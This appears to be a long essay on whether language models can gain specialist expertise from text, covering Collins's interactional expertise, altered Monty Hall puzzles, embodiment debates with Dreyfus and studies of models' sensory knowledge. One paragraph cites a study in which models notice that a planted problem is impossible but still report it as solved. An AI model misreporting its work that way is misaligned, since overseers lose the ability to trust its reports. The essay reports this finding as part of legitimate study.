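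Collins, Ginsparg and Reyes-Galindo (2017), in *A note concerning Primary Source Knowledge*, used software to test whether such a paper could be identified from its text. The preprint server arXiv, where physicists post papers before publication, runs every submission through an automatic filter. The filter compares the paper's technical vocabulary with that of existing research communities. It then measures how often the author uses very common words, which also differs between insiders and outsiders. In one year human moderators rejected 537 of 55,667 physics submissions, and the filter had flagged 88 percent of the rejected papers that it could process.

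The filter would have flagged the fringe paper, but it passed Weber's. It also passed a 1989 paper that reported signals from a supernova in Weber's detector and another in Rome, and a 1978 paper on the pressure of sound waves. Reyes-Galindo, then a young physicist, had once cited the 1978 paper with the approval of a senior co-author. A referee told them to remove the citation because it might revive a "silly polemic" from the 1970s, a risk the co-author had missed despite having published in acoustics.

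Counting citations doesn't solve the problem. By August 2015, Weber's paper had eight citations on Google Scholar, three of them by Collins. Andrew Wakefield's retracted 1998 paper, which started the scare about autism and the MMR vaccine, had 2,142.

Misjudging such papers can lead to deaths. In 1999 South Africa's president, Thabo Mbeki, urged members of parliament to read the literature on the internet about the dangers of AZT, a drug that reduces the risk of a mother passing HIV to her child. They could find papers there by scientists who had once led the field but whose papers specialists no longer took seriously. A politician could not have learned this from the papers themselves. Collins and colleagues repeat an estimate that the resulting policy led to 10,000 avoidable deaths.

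They do not rule out that better software could make these judgements, and a language model is very different from a filter that counts words. Collins and Thorne themselves provide some evidence of this. In April 2025 they asked a panel of models whether vaccines cause autism. Every model answered no, and most cited the discrediting of Wakefield's study. The study's thousands of citations did not mislead the models, presumably because so many people have written about why it is wrong.

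The rejection of Weber's 1996 paper is also documented in print, largely because Collins wrote about it, so a model that dismisses the paper today may simply have learned to do so from him. A fair test would use papers that insiders disregard but whose rejection nobody has yet written about. *Large language models eroding science understanding* (2026) does not test this because its questions, such as whether anyone has detected gravitational waves, concern settled physics.

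A model that passed such a test would also copy the specialists' mistakes. *Automating the Horae* (Reyes-Galindo, 2016) reports significant negative consequences for authors whom arXiv's filtering had kept out of its main categories. Physicists at least make exceptions. Because of Weber's reputation, neutrino researchers once gave another of his strange ideas a proper hearing before rejecting it.

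### Cars and goats after the apocalypse

Collins and Thorne altered the famous Monty Hall problem to see how models handle a question that nobody has written about. In the original, a game show hides a car in one of three boxes and a goat in each of the others. The contestant picks box A. The host, who knows where the car is, opens box C to reveal a goat and offers a switch to box B. The contestant should switch, because A has a one-in-three chance of holding the car and B now has a two-in-three chance.

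In 2023, ChatGPT failed a version of the Monty Hall problem, devised by the blogger Colin Fraser, in which the boxes had glass doors. The contestant could see the car, but ChatGPT still recommended switching on grounds of probability. For their new version, Collins and Thorne made the players survivors of an apocalypse and changed nothing else. A survivor might well prefer a goat, which gives milk and meat, to a car without petrol. In that case the contestant should stay with box A, which has a two-thirds probability of holding a goat.

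In late April 2025 they put this question to 20 models, and all 20 advised switching. Seven mentioned the apocalypse, but none considered that it might change what the contestant wanted. Claude's answer referred to limited resources and then concluded that "the math remains the same".

The researchers also collected 14 answers from people and kept ten. All ten raised the possibility that a goat might now be worth more than a car, which the models had missed. One explained, "It's about context, innit?" The ten didn't all reach the same decision, and two wrongly thought the odds were now even.

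This striking contrast comes from an unequal comparison. Just before asking the new question, Collins and Thorne explained the original puzzle and its solution to the people but not to the models. Anyone who has just heard the standard answer will suspect that the apocalypse is there for a reason. Two of the four excluded people answered "yes" or "no, don't change" without explaining why, so nobody knows whether they had thought of the goat. The other two were excluded for disputing the original solution. The 20 models also came from only ten companies, with six from OpenAI and four from Google, and models from the same company are likely to make the same mistakes.

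The models' answer is also defensible. The survivors had agreed to play the Monty Hall game, where the car is the prize. Exam questions often contain a story that makes no difference to the calculation, and a good student ignores it. *The Carwash Test, Part II*, a May 2026 blog post by chorrocks, contains a question with less room for dispute: should someone with a dirty car walk or drive to a carwash 100 feet away? The car has to be there, so the answer is to drive.

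Silence about the goat also doesn't prove that a model failed to think of it. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem yet still report it* (2026) found that models given technical problems with planted flaws can notice that a problem is impossible and still report it as solved. The obvious follow-up would be to ask each model whether the setting could affect the answer. If a model then mentioned the goat, it had the knowledge but misjudged what to mention.

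Nobody seems to have published a rerun of the goat question on the models of late 2026. Tests of other altered puzzles suggest that the weakness outlasted the models of April 2025:

- *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) gave 11 models 25 classic puzzles and 149 variants with different answers. The best models were nearly perfect on the originals but did much worse on the variants, often repeating the stock solution. Prompts that made them reason in a structured way helped without closing the gap.
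- *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) included a Monty Hall variant in which the contestant should not switch. Several models still said "switch".
- *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) tested 38 models on graduate economics problems. Adding an irrelevant detail reduced their accuracy from 55 to 44 percent, while their answers stayed just as consistent from one attempt to the next.

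The economics result complicates the explanation that models just ignore context. In those problems, models often failed to disregard an irrelevant added detail, whereas in the goat question they disregarded one that mattered. Both errors are failures to judge relevance, a skill Collins believes people acquire from one another. But the economics problems had definite answers that anyone could work out alone, so failing them is at least as likely to reflect weak reasoning as a lack of socialisation.

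### Better models or more writing

Collins and Thorne conclude from the history of these puzzles that models in general seem to get cleverer only because people do, a bold extension of their explanation of ChatGPT's success with the glass doors. They expected models to treat the goat question differently within a year or two of their paper's publication in April 2026.

Something like this certainly happens. It also fits the dice study, in which models still failed on a reversed Monty Hall problem years after other models had learned to solve the version with glass doors. Too much writing about a problem can also do harm, an effect the authors call overshadowing. Someone told GPT-4o that a dead cat had been put in a box with a radioactive isotope and asked how likely the cat was to be alive a day later. The model said 50 percent, which is the standard answer for Schrödinger's cat, but that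 cat starts out alive.

The word "only" makes the claim too strong. Elsewhere in the paper, Collins and Thorne accept that a model's design, size and training can improve its performance, and they limit their claim to sudden improvements on particular families of questions. This narrower claim is plausible, but it doesn't support the conclusion that all the intelligence is in the humans.

Their own evidence contains a counterexample. After ChatGPT had mastered the version with glass doors, Collins tried one with opaque doors in which the goats defecated on their way into the boxes. ChatGPT handled it perfectly. The authors call this a puzzle. It is a problem for their theory because it's hard to believe that many people had discussed this version online. Perhaps ChatGPT had learned from the glass doors that visible clues matter. That would be a modest generalization, but still more than repeating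 what someone had written.

Results on the economics problems support the same conclusion. The best of the 38 models solved 83 percent of the unaltered problems, and the worst solved 27 percent. Their developers could all draw on much the same public literature, though some had more recent or better data, so differences in human writing can hardly explain the whole gap. Many recent models have also practiced on graded problems, which rewards reasoning that no person had to write out.

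Success on the goat question would not show who is right, because people who believe that models are getting better at reasoning also predict that success. A better experiment would pair the published question with a new one of the same kind that its inventors kept offline. If later models solved only the published question, that would favour Collins and Thorne. If they solved both, they could not have relied on human discussion of the new one.

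Collins's own theory raises a more basic difficulty. If individuals draw their knowledge from groups, then a physicist's intelligence is also largely "in" other humans. Collins and Thorne notice the problem but decline to discuss whether growing understanding in people amounts to the same thing. Yet depending on the group can't by itself disqualify the model if it doesn't disqualify the physicist. The difference between them must lie in which groups each can learn from, and how.

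### If models could listen

Collins and Thorne are more open on this point than their conclusion suggests. They think the technology is almost ready for someone to place a model in a community like the gravitational-wave physicists and let it learn from their conversation, as Collins did over 45 years. The model would lack a general apprenticeship in physics, but Collins lacked one too and still did well in two imitation games. Collins and Thorne would also like to use such models for experiments on socialisation that would be unethical with children.

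They also think it is dangerous to feed models speech indiscriminately. Scientists control who takes part in their discussions, and developers could not correct so much speech afterwards. A model would need to hear the right people in a sensible order, as a child does in a family.

This concession moves the dispute away from the difference between speech and text. A transcript of a meeting is text, and Collins and Thorne count emails as conversation once the people writing them have got to know each other face to face. A language-only model trained on the private emails of LIGO's physicists would therefore have access to much of the talk that they say models lack. Models lack that access today mostly because the talk is confidential.

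A model that read the specialists' emails would still be observing the group without taking part in it. Members also make mistakes in front of the others, who correct them. Collins discovered his mistake about underground detectors only after giving his answer and comparing it with the physicists'. An experiment could settle whether a model needs that kind of correction from the specialists themselves or could get enough of it from watching them correct each other.

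### Hypernormal science

The theory allows for machines to do less badly in some domains than in others. *Hypernormal science and its significance* (Collins, Shrager and colleagues, 2023) defines a hypernormal domain as one whose members agree so completely on assumptions and methods that they have almost nothing left to dispute. Everyone in it has the same practical skills and can take over a colleague's task after a short introduction. In ordinary science, people share a language but not each other's skills, and they still argue about what counts as a sound procedure.

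Their main example is the routine part of molecular biology. Jeff Shrager, a computer scientist and psychologist, studied the subject from textbooks on a commuter train and then volunteered in a laboratory. In about a year there, he learned most of what he needed for a publishable experiment on how certain microbes protect themselves from strong light. The laboratory relied on a manual so complete that people followed it like a cookbook. When he needed custom pieces of DNA, he ordered them online and added water. Critics later questioned his decision to switch the lights abruptly on and off instead of imitating dawn and dusk, but nobody questioned his laboratory technique.

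Once a domain reaches this stage, its members can hand work to commercial firms, then to people with only brief instructions, and finally to machines. The same field may contain both kinds of work. Physicists struggled for decades to calculate the first waveform for two merging black holes. The calculation then became routine, and they had a bank of about 250,000 waveforms ready when LIGO made its first detection.

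Collins and Thorne predict that machines will contribute new knowledge only in domains that are close to hypernormal. In those domains, a machine can practise far more than any person under rules that everyone accepts. Elsewhere, they argue, it has no way to tell a promising new idea from a worthless one. If they are right, this suggests that overseers should rely on models for routine molecular biology sooner than for a dispute about a new type of detector.

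The prediction is useful only if people classify the domain before they see what the machine can do. Otherwise they can explain any success by saying the domain was hypernormal all along. The 2023 paper gives suitable criteria, such as how long newcomers take to become useful and whether colleagues can swap jobs. Research mathematics, where AI systems proved famous conjectures in 2026, is hard to classify by those criteria because mathematicians agree on what counts as a proof, but a specialist in one area can't simply take over the work of a specialist in another.

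## The view that expert language requires a body

Collins thinks language models fall short because they have not lived among experts. An older objection is that they have no bodies. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus raised it in a 1967 paper, "Why Computers Must Have Bodies in Order to Be Intelligent", and argued about it with Collins from the early 1990s until Dreyfus died in 2017. If Dreyfus was right, a model could be trained on everything surgeons have said to one another and still not understand surgery.

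### Surgeons and coaches

Guo (2026), in *The Body-Related Controversy in Embodied Cognition*, traces Dreyfus's view to phenomenology, a philosophical tradition that starts from how people experience the world. On this view, people first learn to cope with things by moving among them and handling them. Facts and rules come later and capture only part of that skill. Experts respond to a situation by intuition, so somebody who has only the rules lacks what guides an expert. Dreyfus argued that a computer can work only with what people have defined and encoded.

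In *Response to Selinger on Dreyfus*, Collins (2007) repeats Dreyfus's remark that a person might master the way surgeons talk but would not understand surgery without being able to tell thousands of different cuts apart and judge which was appropriate. Collins replied that one could learn to speak fluently about the cuts, including the purpose of each, without recognizing any of them on sight.

Their disagreement was partly about the meaning of "understand". Interactional expertise requires only that a person talk and judge as surgeons do. Dreyfus's argument counts against it only if someone who can't tell the cuts apart will eventually say something about them that no surgeon would.

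Collins thought Dreyfus's position had absurd consequences. According to *Interactional Imogen* (Collins, 2020), it implied that nobody could coach a sport well without having played it at the highest level, and it could not explain how managers of large scientific projects could make sound technical decisions about work they had never done.

The philosopher Evan Selinger argued that Dreyfus's reasoning applied only to the AI of Dreyfus's day, which ran on rules that programmers had written out. Collins answered that Dreyfus often seemed to claim more, but that if Selinger was right, he disagreed with Dreyfus less than he had thought. Language models don't run on such rules, so on Selinger's reading Dreyfus's original argument doesn't cover them.

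### The lion and the chair

Ludwig Wittgenstein wrote that if a lion could talk, we would not understand it. Dreyfus attributed this to the lion's body. Lions' knees don't bend as ours do, so lions would have no use for chairs and no concept of a chair.

Collins answered in a 1996 review, which Collins and Evans quote, that this argument confuses an individual with a group. He argued that we would fail to understand a talking lion because most of its friends would have lions' bodies and lions' interests. If someone found a lion cub that could converse and raised it among people, it would learn to talk about chairs as people do, "in spite of its funny legs".

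In *Interactional expertise as a third kind of knowledge*, Collins (2004) splits this view into two claims. He accepts the social embodiment thesis, that a community's language depends on the kind of bodies its members have, but rejects the individual embodiment thesis, that each speaker needs such a body to learn the language.

Collins's boldest example is a person who has been blind and in a wheelchair since birth. He proposes that this person could, in principle, come to understand tennis as well as a lifelong player just by talking at length with tennis players. The language of tennis exists only because some people play, but the learner doesn't have to be one of them.

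Collins later weakened the example by suggesting that the claim be limited to people whose disability began early in life, after birth. He reasoned that children who grow up without language never become fluent, because part of the brain fails to develop in time, and that a severe disability from birth might similarly affect whatever part of the brain a grasp of tennis requires. Limiting the claim protects the theory against one kind of counterexample, but it also means accepting that early bodily experience may prepare a person to learn from talk.

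### Madeleine

The wheelchair example is based on a real woman, whom the neurologist Oliver Sacks called Madeleine. She had been blind and severely disabled from birth and could not perform simple tasks for herself, but she spoke fluently. The AI researcher Douglas Lenat used her case against Dreyfus, arguing that if she could learn language from conversation with her carers, a computer without a human body could be fluent too. Collins agreed that language doesn't require a human-like body, but he still thought computers could not be intelligent, because nobody could socialise them.

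Dreyfus and Selinger replied that Madeleine did have a body, with an inside and an outside, a front and a back, and that she could move and had feelings. Selinger and Mix had already objected that Collins misunderstood embodiment. In the four-part exchange *Interactional expertise and embodiment* (Selinger, Dreyfus and Collins, 2007), Selinger challenged Collins to show how an entity with no body could become fluent in any language. Collins conceded that he had shown slightly less about the body's irrelevance than he had thought. But he pointed out that Selinger's argument required only a very minimal body, and said researchers should study how the ability to join a community declines as the body becomes more minimal.

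Guo makes a related objection to Collins's other evidence. Colour-blind people and sociologists who learn physics talk are adults who formed their basic concepts while moving around in the world. Their cases show that someone who already has a language can extend it through talk, but not that anyone could acquire a first language that way. Guo also recounts an experiment from the 2007 exchange that would settle the matter but that nobody should run. It would keep a baby in a coma from birth, inside a machine that blocked out nearly all sensation, and let Collins talk to it for years.

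A language-only model is the closest thing anyone has built to that baby, though it lacks a human brain. In 2007 neither side could point to a fluent speaker that had never had a body, and now there are many. Early models such as GPT-3 learned from text alone and wrote fluent English, which answers Selinger's challenge for ordinary language. Dreyfus could have objected that these models don't understand what they write, but that is different from claiming that they could not become fluent.

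Both sides treated Madeleine's case as stronger evidence than it is. Collins and Evans admit that Sacks's account is not a reliable source for this purpose, because he was writing about something else. Nobody tried to find the limits of what she could discuss.

### What practice might add

Rodrigo Ribeiro, who had helped run the first imitation games as Collins and Evans's student, later spent a year working with Dreyfus. In *The value of practice* (2016), Ribeiro and Lima argued that practice gives people an understanding that talk cannot. They distinguished three ways of learning about a practice: only talking about it, also seeing it up close, and doing it. They argued that how a person learns determines how much they understand, and that nobody had produced an example of interactional expertise gained from talk alone; Collins himself had walked around gravitational-wave detectors.

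Collins and Evans (2016), in *A thousand words is worth a picture*, replied that Ribeiro and Lima had confused what is helpful with what is necessary. Trainees had said that visiting their future workplace was useful, but this doesn't show that they could not have learned the same language from much longer conversations.

Collins and Evans also questioned what people gain from being near the apparatus. Visitors to a gravitational-wave detector see concrete covers, steel tubes and screens they can't interpret. Francis Halzen, who directs IceCube, a neutrino detector in the ice at the South Pole, has never been there. But he often visited the laboratory in Wisconsin where engineers built the detector's components, so Collins and Evans don't treat his case as decisive.

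A better example comes from TAMA, a detector in Tokyo that suffered from unexplained noise. Many physicists blamed light scattering off the inside of the beam tube. Collins's host told him this was wrong, because knocking on the tube or shaking it didn't affect the output. Collins later repeated this to Gary Sanders, LIGO's project manager, who changed his mind. Sanders had certainly not knocked on the tube himself. Collins can't remember whether he had, and it made no difference to the argument.

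The story shows that a description can replace a particular experience. But everyone in it had knocked on other objects and felt them shake, so the story leaves open whether the description would have meant as much to someone who had never touched anything.

Collins and Evans's closest case to learning from talk alone is that of the blind people who passed as sighted. A judge asked one of them how accurately a person could tell whether a tennis ball had touched the line or landed a millimetre or two outside it. The blind participant answered that tennis players are often badly placed to judge because they are not usually parallel with the line, and that even a line judge could not detect a single millimetre. The participant had lost their sight in early childhood, probably too soon to have learned about tennis or millimetres by looking. This impressive answer can't have required seeing a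 tennis match, but a blind person also knows from moving around what it means to stand in line with something.

Ribeiro and Lima argued instead that the results of the imitation games depended more on the judges' knowledge than on the pretenders'. Colour-blind judges know that other people wrongly think colour-blind people read traffic lights by the position of the lamps, so they can use this mistake to expose a pretender. People who see colour have no comparable way to expose a colour-blind pretender. Collins and Evans accepted that judges matter, but replied that you learn what other people believe about you by talking with them. A colour-blind pretender also still has to give convincing answers, so weak questions can explain only part of the pretender's success.

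### Which kind of body a model lacks

By 2020 Collins had decided that the dispute conflated three meanings of "body". The table applies them to the main cases. The column for models follows from his definitions.

| Meaning of "body" | Madeleine | A lion | A language-only model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual body, able to carry out the practice under discussion | No | No | No |
| Generalised body, with senses, movement and a feeling for up and down | Yes, though without sight | Yes | No |
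| Species body, of the kind whose evolution produced the human brain | Yes | No | No |

Collins still thinks that learning to talk about a practice doesn't depend on the individual's body. Someone who accepts that Collins can discuss detectors without having built one can't dismiss a model's talk about surgery just because the model has never held a scalpel. In his 2007 reply, Collins wrote that no machine would pass a well-designed Turing test "unless we find some means of embedding it ...", but that a machine would probably need no more than a minimal body. His objection to models therefore has to rest mainly on their lack of socialisation.

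Selinger had the generalised body in mind. Collins finds the arguments for this idea unsatisfactory, partly because nobody has said how many senses a creature could lose before it no longer had a generalised body. He allows that a computer might need such a body, but thinks defenders of the idea have yet to show that it does.

The species body led Collins to change his mind about Lenat's argument, which he concluded was "not so decisive after all". Cats and dogs live with people from birth, in conditions much like those of a human baby, and none has learned to talk. They lack a suitable brain, and the human brain evolved along with human hands, upright walking and speech. Madeleine inherited such a brain, which computers do not inherit. Collins added that if engineers could build an equivalent brain by other means, it could learn any human culture from conversation, without a body capable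 of that culture's practices.

Language models have since weakened this argument. In 2020 Collins gave an example of ordinary understanding that was still beyond computers, the sentence "The trophy will not fit into the suitcase because it is too big" (or "too small"). Translating it into French requires knowing which object "it" refers to. Current models handle such sentences easily, without an evolved brain. This makes it hard to argue that the wrong kind of brain prevents them from mastering the talk of a specialist community, though it doesn't show that they can.

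Collins also suggests in a footnote that a fourth kind of body may matter, one that can give rise to trust. People build knowledge by trusting one another, and he sees no way at present to make a non-living thing worthy of trust. This point concerns community membership as much as bodies.

### What blind people know about how things look

The generalised body remains the serious difficulty, because a language-only model has no senses. If missing one sense leaves a gap in what a person can say, missing all of them should leave a larger gap. The best human evidence comes from people who have never seen or who lost their sight very early.

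Many blind people know that red is closer to orange than to green and that people arrange colours in a circle, according to the *Consensus Paper*, a joint review of research on abstract concepts. They can also reason about what causes an object to have its colour. Barilari, de Heering and colleagues (2018), in *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?*, found that early blind people share the odd intuition that red is heavier than yellow, though to a lesser extent than sighted people. Language can apparently pass on much of an association that seems sensory.

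The gaps appear in the finer details. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* summarizes a study by Kim and colleagues, from the neuroscientist Marina Bedny's laboratory, in which blind and sighted people compared animals by appearance. Both groups ranked bears and cows as smaller than elephants and rhinos, but only the sighted people thought a bear was bigger than a cow. In a study by Connolly and colleagues, most blind participants accurately named the colours of fruits and vegetables. When asked to sort them into groups, however, the blind participants did not use colour.

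One possible explanation is that sighted people rarely mention what everyone can see, such as how a bear compares in size with a cow. In Collins's terms this would be relational tacit knowledge, and a model could learn it from text that gives the animals' sizes. The fruit-sorting result is different because those participants mostly knew the colours but did not treat them as important. A list of facts would not necessarily change that.

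It is also possible that blind people succeed by using their other senses. John Locke wrote of a blind man who thought scarlet was like the sound of a trumpet. If blind people generally understood colour this way, we could learn little from their success about a language-only model, which can't hear. *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment* describes a brain-imaging experiment in which sighted and blind people judged how similar colour words were. The similarities showed up in the visual cortex of the sighted people and in language-related regions of the blind people. Blind people therefore seem to hold at least this knowledge in a form that depends on language, which makes the comparison with models more reasonable.

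### What models know about the senses

In *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities* (2023), Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues studied how much information about the senses can be recovered from text. They gave GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 written descriptions of pairs of colours, sounds or tastes and asked how similar the two were. Each prompt included three examples of human ratings. They averaged ten ratings per pair from each model and correlated the averages with human data, where 1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 none.

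| Sense | What people and models compared | Correlation with people | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pitch | 25 tones across two octaves | 0.92 | GPT-4 |
| Loudness | 8 tones between 71.1 and 74.6 decibels | 0.89 | GPT-3.5 |
| Colour | 14 colours | 0.89 | GPT-4 |
| Consonants | 16 recorded speech sounds | 0.57 | GPT-4 |
| Taste | 10 flavours, such as salt and quinine | 0.54 | GPT-3.5 |
| Timbre | 12 musical instruments | 0.42 | GPT-3.5 |

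The models recovered some of the structure of human perception. Western listeners hear two notes an octave apart as especially similar, and the models rated them that way too. GPT-4's colour ratings produced the colour wheel. The low figure for consonants is not a failure, because the ratings from one half of the human participants correlated at only 0.46 with those from the other half.

The notation probably helped the models. The researchers described each colour by a code for its amounts of red, green and blue, so a model could compare the numbers. Pitch and loudness have numerical scales too. GPT-4 explained its pitch ratings by octaves and frequency ratios, as a deaf student of music theory might. Taste and timbre, which have no simple scale, had the lowest correlations. This suggests that models do best where people have already turned a sensation into numbers, though six senses are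 too few to establish it.

GPT-4 had learned from images as well as text, but its advantage over the other models' average was no larger for colour (0.15) than for pitch (0.16) or taste (0.16). When people and models named 330 colours, GPT-4's names were closer to people's than the older models' were, but it called 46 of the colours turquoise, while people called only 15 turquoise.

Language models do less well when they rate words. *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023), the preprint of a study that Xu and colleagues published in 2025, compared models' ratings with people's on many features of words. Learning from language seemed to be enough for features such as how emotional a word is. The models' knowledge of how people perceive things or act on them with their bodies was "impoverished" by comparison. The preprint also suggests that partial access to the senses might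 be enough to make up the difference.

*Exploring Multimodal Perception in Large Language Models Through Perceptual Strength Ratings* (2025) found a smaller gap. Three of the four GPT models rated how strongly words relate to each sense in much the same pattern as people did, but all four models' ratings differed from people's more than people's ratings differed from one another.

Some of these gaps can be closed without senses. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* describes a study by Wu and colleagues in which further training on some of the human ratings substantially improved models' ratings. That training gave the models numbers, not touch or smell, so either they already had much of the knowledge but had not been applying it to the rating scale as people do, or they learned it from the numbers.

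The gap has persisted in newer models on a different task. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) repeated two experiments in which people list the properties of abstract concepts, this time with 21 models. The models consistently differed from people in how they tied these concepts to experience. But the researchers also found features related to the senses, inner states and social life inside two of Google's Gemma models. A model may therefore represent a connection that doesn't appear in the properties it lists.

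None of these studies tested whether a specialist would notice the difference in conversation. Blind people also differ measurably from sighted people in what they know about appearance, but sighted judges mostly failed to identify them in the Cardiff game. A gap in ratings is a reason to look for a gap in expert talk, especially in fields such as wine tasting or instrument making, where experts talk about sensations that nobody measures.

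### Seeing and talking about seeing

Most leading models now accept images, so researchers can compare how well they see with how well they talk. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 short problems that people find easy. In one, the model has to look at a picture of coffee mugs and count those at the front with no steam rising from them. The problems come in groups of four similar ones, and at least three of four people had solved the original problem in each group.

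Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the models' wrong answers. The model misjudged a position, direction or path in an image in 31 percent of wrong answers, and miscounted objects in 23 percent. Another language model assigned these causes and the researchers only spot-checked them, but a second model that classified the errors attributed nearly the same share to perception. Only 8 percent of wrong answers came from giving the familiar answer to an altered question or accepting a false premise, the kind of mistake Collins and Thorne studied.

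The 73 percent partly reflects the choice of problems. Kelly and colleagues chose problems that at least one model got wrong, and 58 percent of these included images. Still, the models gave at least about twice as many wrong answers per problem with an image as per problem without one.

More reasoning did little to improve models' performance on vision problems. When the researchers reduced Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from high to low, the share of groups of mathematical and symbolic problems it solved reliably fell from 97.5 to 55.1 percent, while the share for vision fell only from 69.9 to 66.8 percent. A group counted as reliably solved if the model answered all four of its problems correctly on four attempts each. People and models also tended to do poorly on different tasks. People were least accurate at logical deduction, which the models almost always got right, while models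 did poorly at counting objects and reading text in images, which people found easy.

Other tests from late 2026 support the same conclusion. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), every model failed on 61.8 percent of the counting questions. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) sorted 8,573 failures by 24 models on visual puzzles and attributed 53 percent to perception and only 5 percent to abstract reasoning. Most of the rest were failures to infer something the picture implied.

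These results do not prove that a model needs a body to see. GPT-6.2 Astra, the best model in Kelly and colleagues' test, reliably solved 90.2 percent of the vision groups, and Claude Fable 5.1 only 30.5 percent, though neither has a body. *FlowBench* (2026) found GPT-6 Astra better than people at some judgements of distance from images. It correctly answered 85.6 percent of questions about whether objects lay within a given distance, compared with 71.3 percent for people, though the model and the people did not answer exactly the same questions.

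The results do show that talking about visible things and seeing them are separate abilities. A blind person can explain why a line judge might miss a ball one millimetre out, and a model that can explain what a colour wheel is can miscount the mugs in a photograph. Dreyfus's surgeon needs both abilities. An overseer might reasonably accept a model's account of why surgeons prefer one cut to another but still have no grounds for trusting it to identify the cut in a photograph.

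## The view that text is enough

The case for learning expertise from text starts with Collins's own view that a community's language carries most of the understanding its members gain from practice, which is how he could argue with Barish about detector noise without having built a detector. If he is right, a system that learns enough of the language should acquire that understanding too.

Collins would answer that people learn such a language only in the right company, and for people he may be right. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, the best-known attack on the idea that text is enough, cite evidence from children. Dutch children who chose to watch German television did not learn German from it. Infants in English-speaking homes learned to tell the sounds of Mandarin apart when a person speaking it played with them, but not when they heard it on television or radio.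 Bender and Koller conclude that nobody should expect machines to learn meaning from text alone either. Yet language models learned to write fluent German mostly from text, so a machine can evidently do without some of the company that a child needs, and evidence that people need immersion is weak evidence that machines do.

### The argument from prediction

In its main training, a language model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, in text that somebody wrote, and is then adjusted to give the actual next token a higher probability. According to the argument from prediction, the best way to improve at this is to recover whatever produced the text. Suppose a passage breaks off after "The referee rejected the paper because". Knowledge of common phrases narrows down the continuation a little, but a system that had learned what gravitational-wave physicists object to would do much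 better. The physicists may never have stated their norms as rules, but the norms still affect what they write, so a model that captures them makes fewer mistakes.

*Meaning without reference in large language models* (Piantadosi and Hill, 2022) compares learning human concepts from text to working out a theory of gravity from measurements of the moon's movement. That is possible because gravity produced the movement, and human concepts likewise produced the text. The paper also cites a physics result showing that researchers can sometimes reconstruct the shape of a many-dimensional system from a record of a single dimension. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, went further in a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He argued that a model can predict the next token well only if it understands the reality that produced the text (reported in The New Atlantis, *The Era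 of Predictive AI Is Almost Over*).

Learning from human writing also need not limit a model to human ability. *GPTs are predictors not imitators*, a 2023 post by Eliezer Yudkowsky, gives the example of a person who makes up a string of nonsense words. Anyone can do that, but a mind that could hear the first three words and give the fourth a 20 percent probability would have to know a great deal about the speaker.

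Two mathematical results make the argument more precise. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024) considers a world with a finite number of states, like the positions in a simple board game, and rules about which tokens may follow in each. Let *s* be any sequence of tokens that leads to state *q*, and let *m*(*a* | *s*) be the probability that the model gives to token *a* after *s*. The model predicts exactly, in the paper's sense, if

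***m*(*a* | *s*) > 0 whenever *a* is allowed in state *q*, and only then.**

The paper proves that a model meets this condition if and only if it has recovered the world's rules, meaning that from every state it allows the same continuations as the world does.

*I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) assumes that hidden concepts generate text and that earlier text affects the next token only through those concepts. Given enough data, a flexible enough model and successful training, the model's predictions converge on the true probabilities of the next token. The proof then connects the model's internal representation of a passage with the probabilities of the concepts behind it.

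Real models meet these conditions only approximately, and the difference matters most for small specialisms. Suppose a training set has ten trillion tokens, and learning which papers gravitational-wave physicists ignore would make a thousand of them easier to predict by one bit each. The average improvement would be a ten-billionth of a bit per token. Models learn many rare facts, so a tiny improvement can be enough. But a model's capacity is limited, so learning a small community's norms competes with learning everything else in the training data, and the theorems don't show what a nearly perfect predictor will miss.

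A model can also predict text accurately without telling the truth. In *To Dissect an Octopus*, a 2020 blog post, the language researcher Julian Michael points out that people seldom write down what is obvious, and asks whether a reader is more likely to come across "pigs fly" or "pigs walk". Michael suggests that a model could learn to make the same omissions, and so represent facts that it rarely reports. If so, an overseer may need to ask about those facts directly, since the model's ordinary answers could leave them out, as experts' writing does.

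### How much talk is already in writing

*Process vs. Product*, an essay on the limits of language models, objects that a model sees only the finished product of writing, never the process. This is largely true of journal articles, which seldom mention failed attempts or the objections a colleague talked the author out of.

But specialists now do a lot of their arguing in writing. Programmers criticize one another's proposed changes in public, and the developers of the Linux operating system have done so on open mailing lists for decades. Some machine-learning conferences publish referees' reports and authors' replies. The US Food and Drug Administration posts transcripts of meetings at which outside experts question a drug's makers. Someone who reads this material can see which objections change people's minds and which they dismiss because the field settled them years ago. Collins learned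 much the same things by sitting in on physicists' meetings.

This weakens the contrast between reading and talking that Collins's ladder of expertise depends on, but only for fields whose members argue in public. People also write differently in public. A referee whose report will appear online may list a paper's technical faults but leave out that nobody in the field has heard of its author.

### Tacit knowledge inside a network

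If a model picked up an unwritten norm, it would have to hold it in some form other than a written rule. Budding (2025) argues in *What Do Large Language Models Know?* that this is possible, using the philosopher Martin Davies's 1990 definition of tacit knowledge.

Davies placed tacit knowledge between storing a rule explicitly and merely conforming to it. An old-fashioned AI program has a rule explicitly if the rule is stored in a database that the program uses. A system merely conforms to a rule if its behaviour fits the rule, whatever happens inside the system. For example, a network that sorts pictures of cats and dogs may conform equally well to a rule about ears and a rule about pupils. A system has tacit knowledge of a rule, in Davies's sense, when the rule is not stored as a statement but some internal structure corresponding to it causes the behaviour.

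Budding explains Davies's three conditions with an imaginary network that completes sentences about tourist attractions with "Paris" or "Berlin":

1. **Semantic description.** The inputs and outputs stand for something. Here they stand for attractions and cities.
2. **Causal systematicity.** Inputs with a common meaning go through a common mechanism. One mechanism handles every sentence about where the Eiffel Tower is, however somebody phrases it.
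3. **Syntactic structure.** Those inputs share some property inside the network that sets off the common mechanism.

A network that had memorized each sentence separately could give the same answers but would fail the second condition. Researchers can tell it apart from a systematic network by changing something inside each one. A single change in the systematic network alters its answers to all the sentences about the Eiffel Tower, while a change in the memorizing network alters only one answer.

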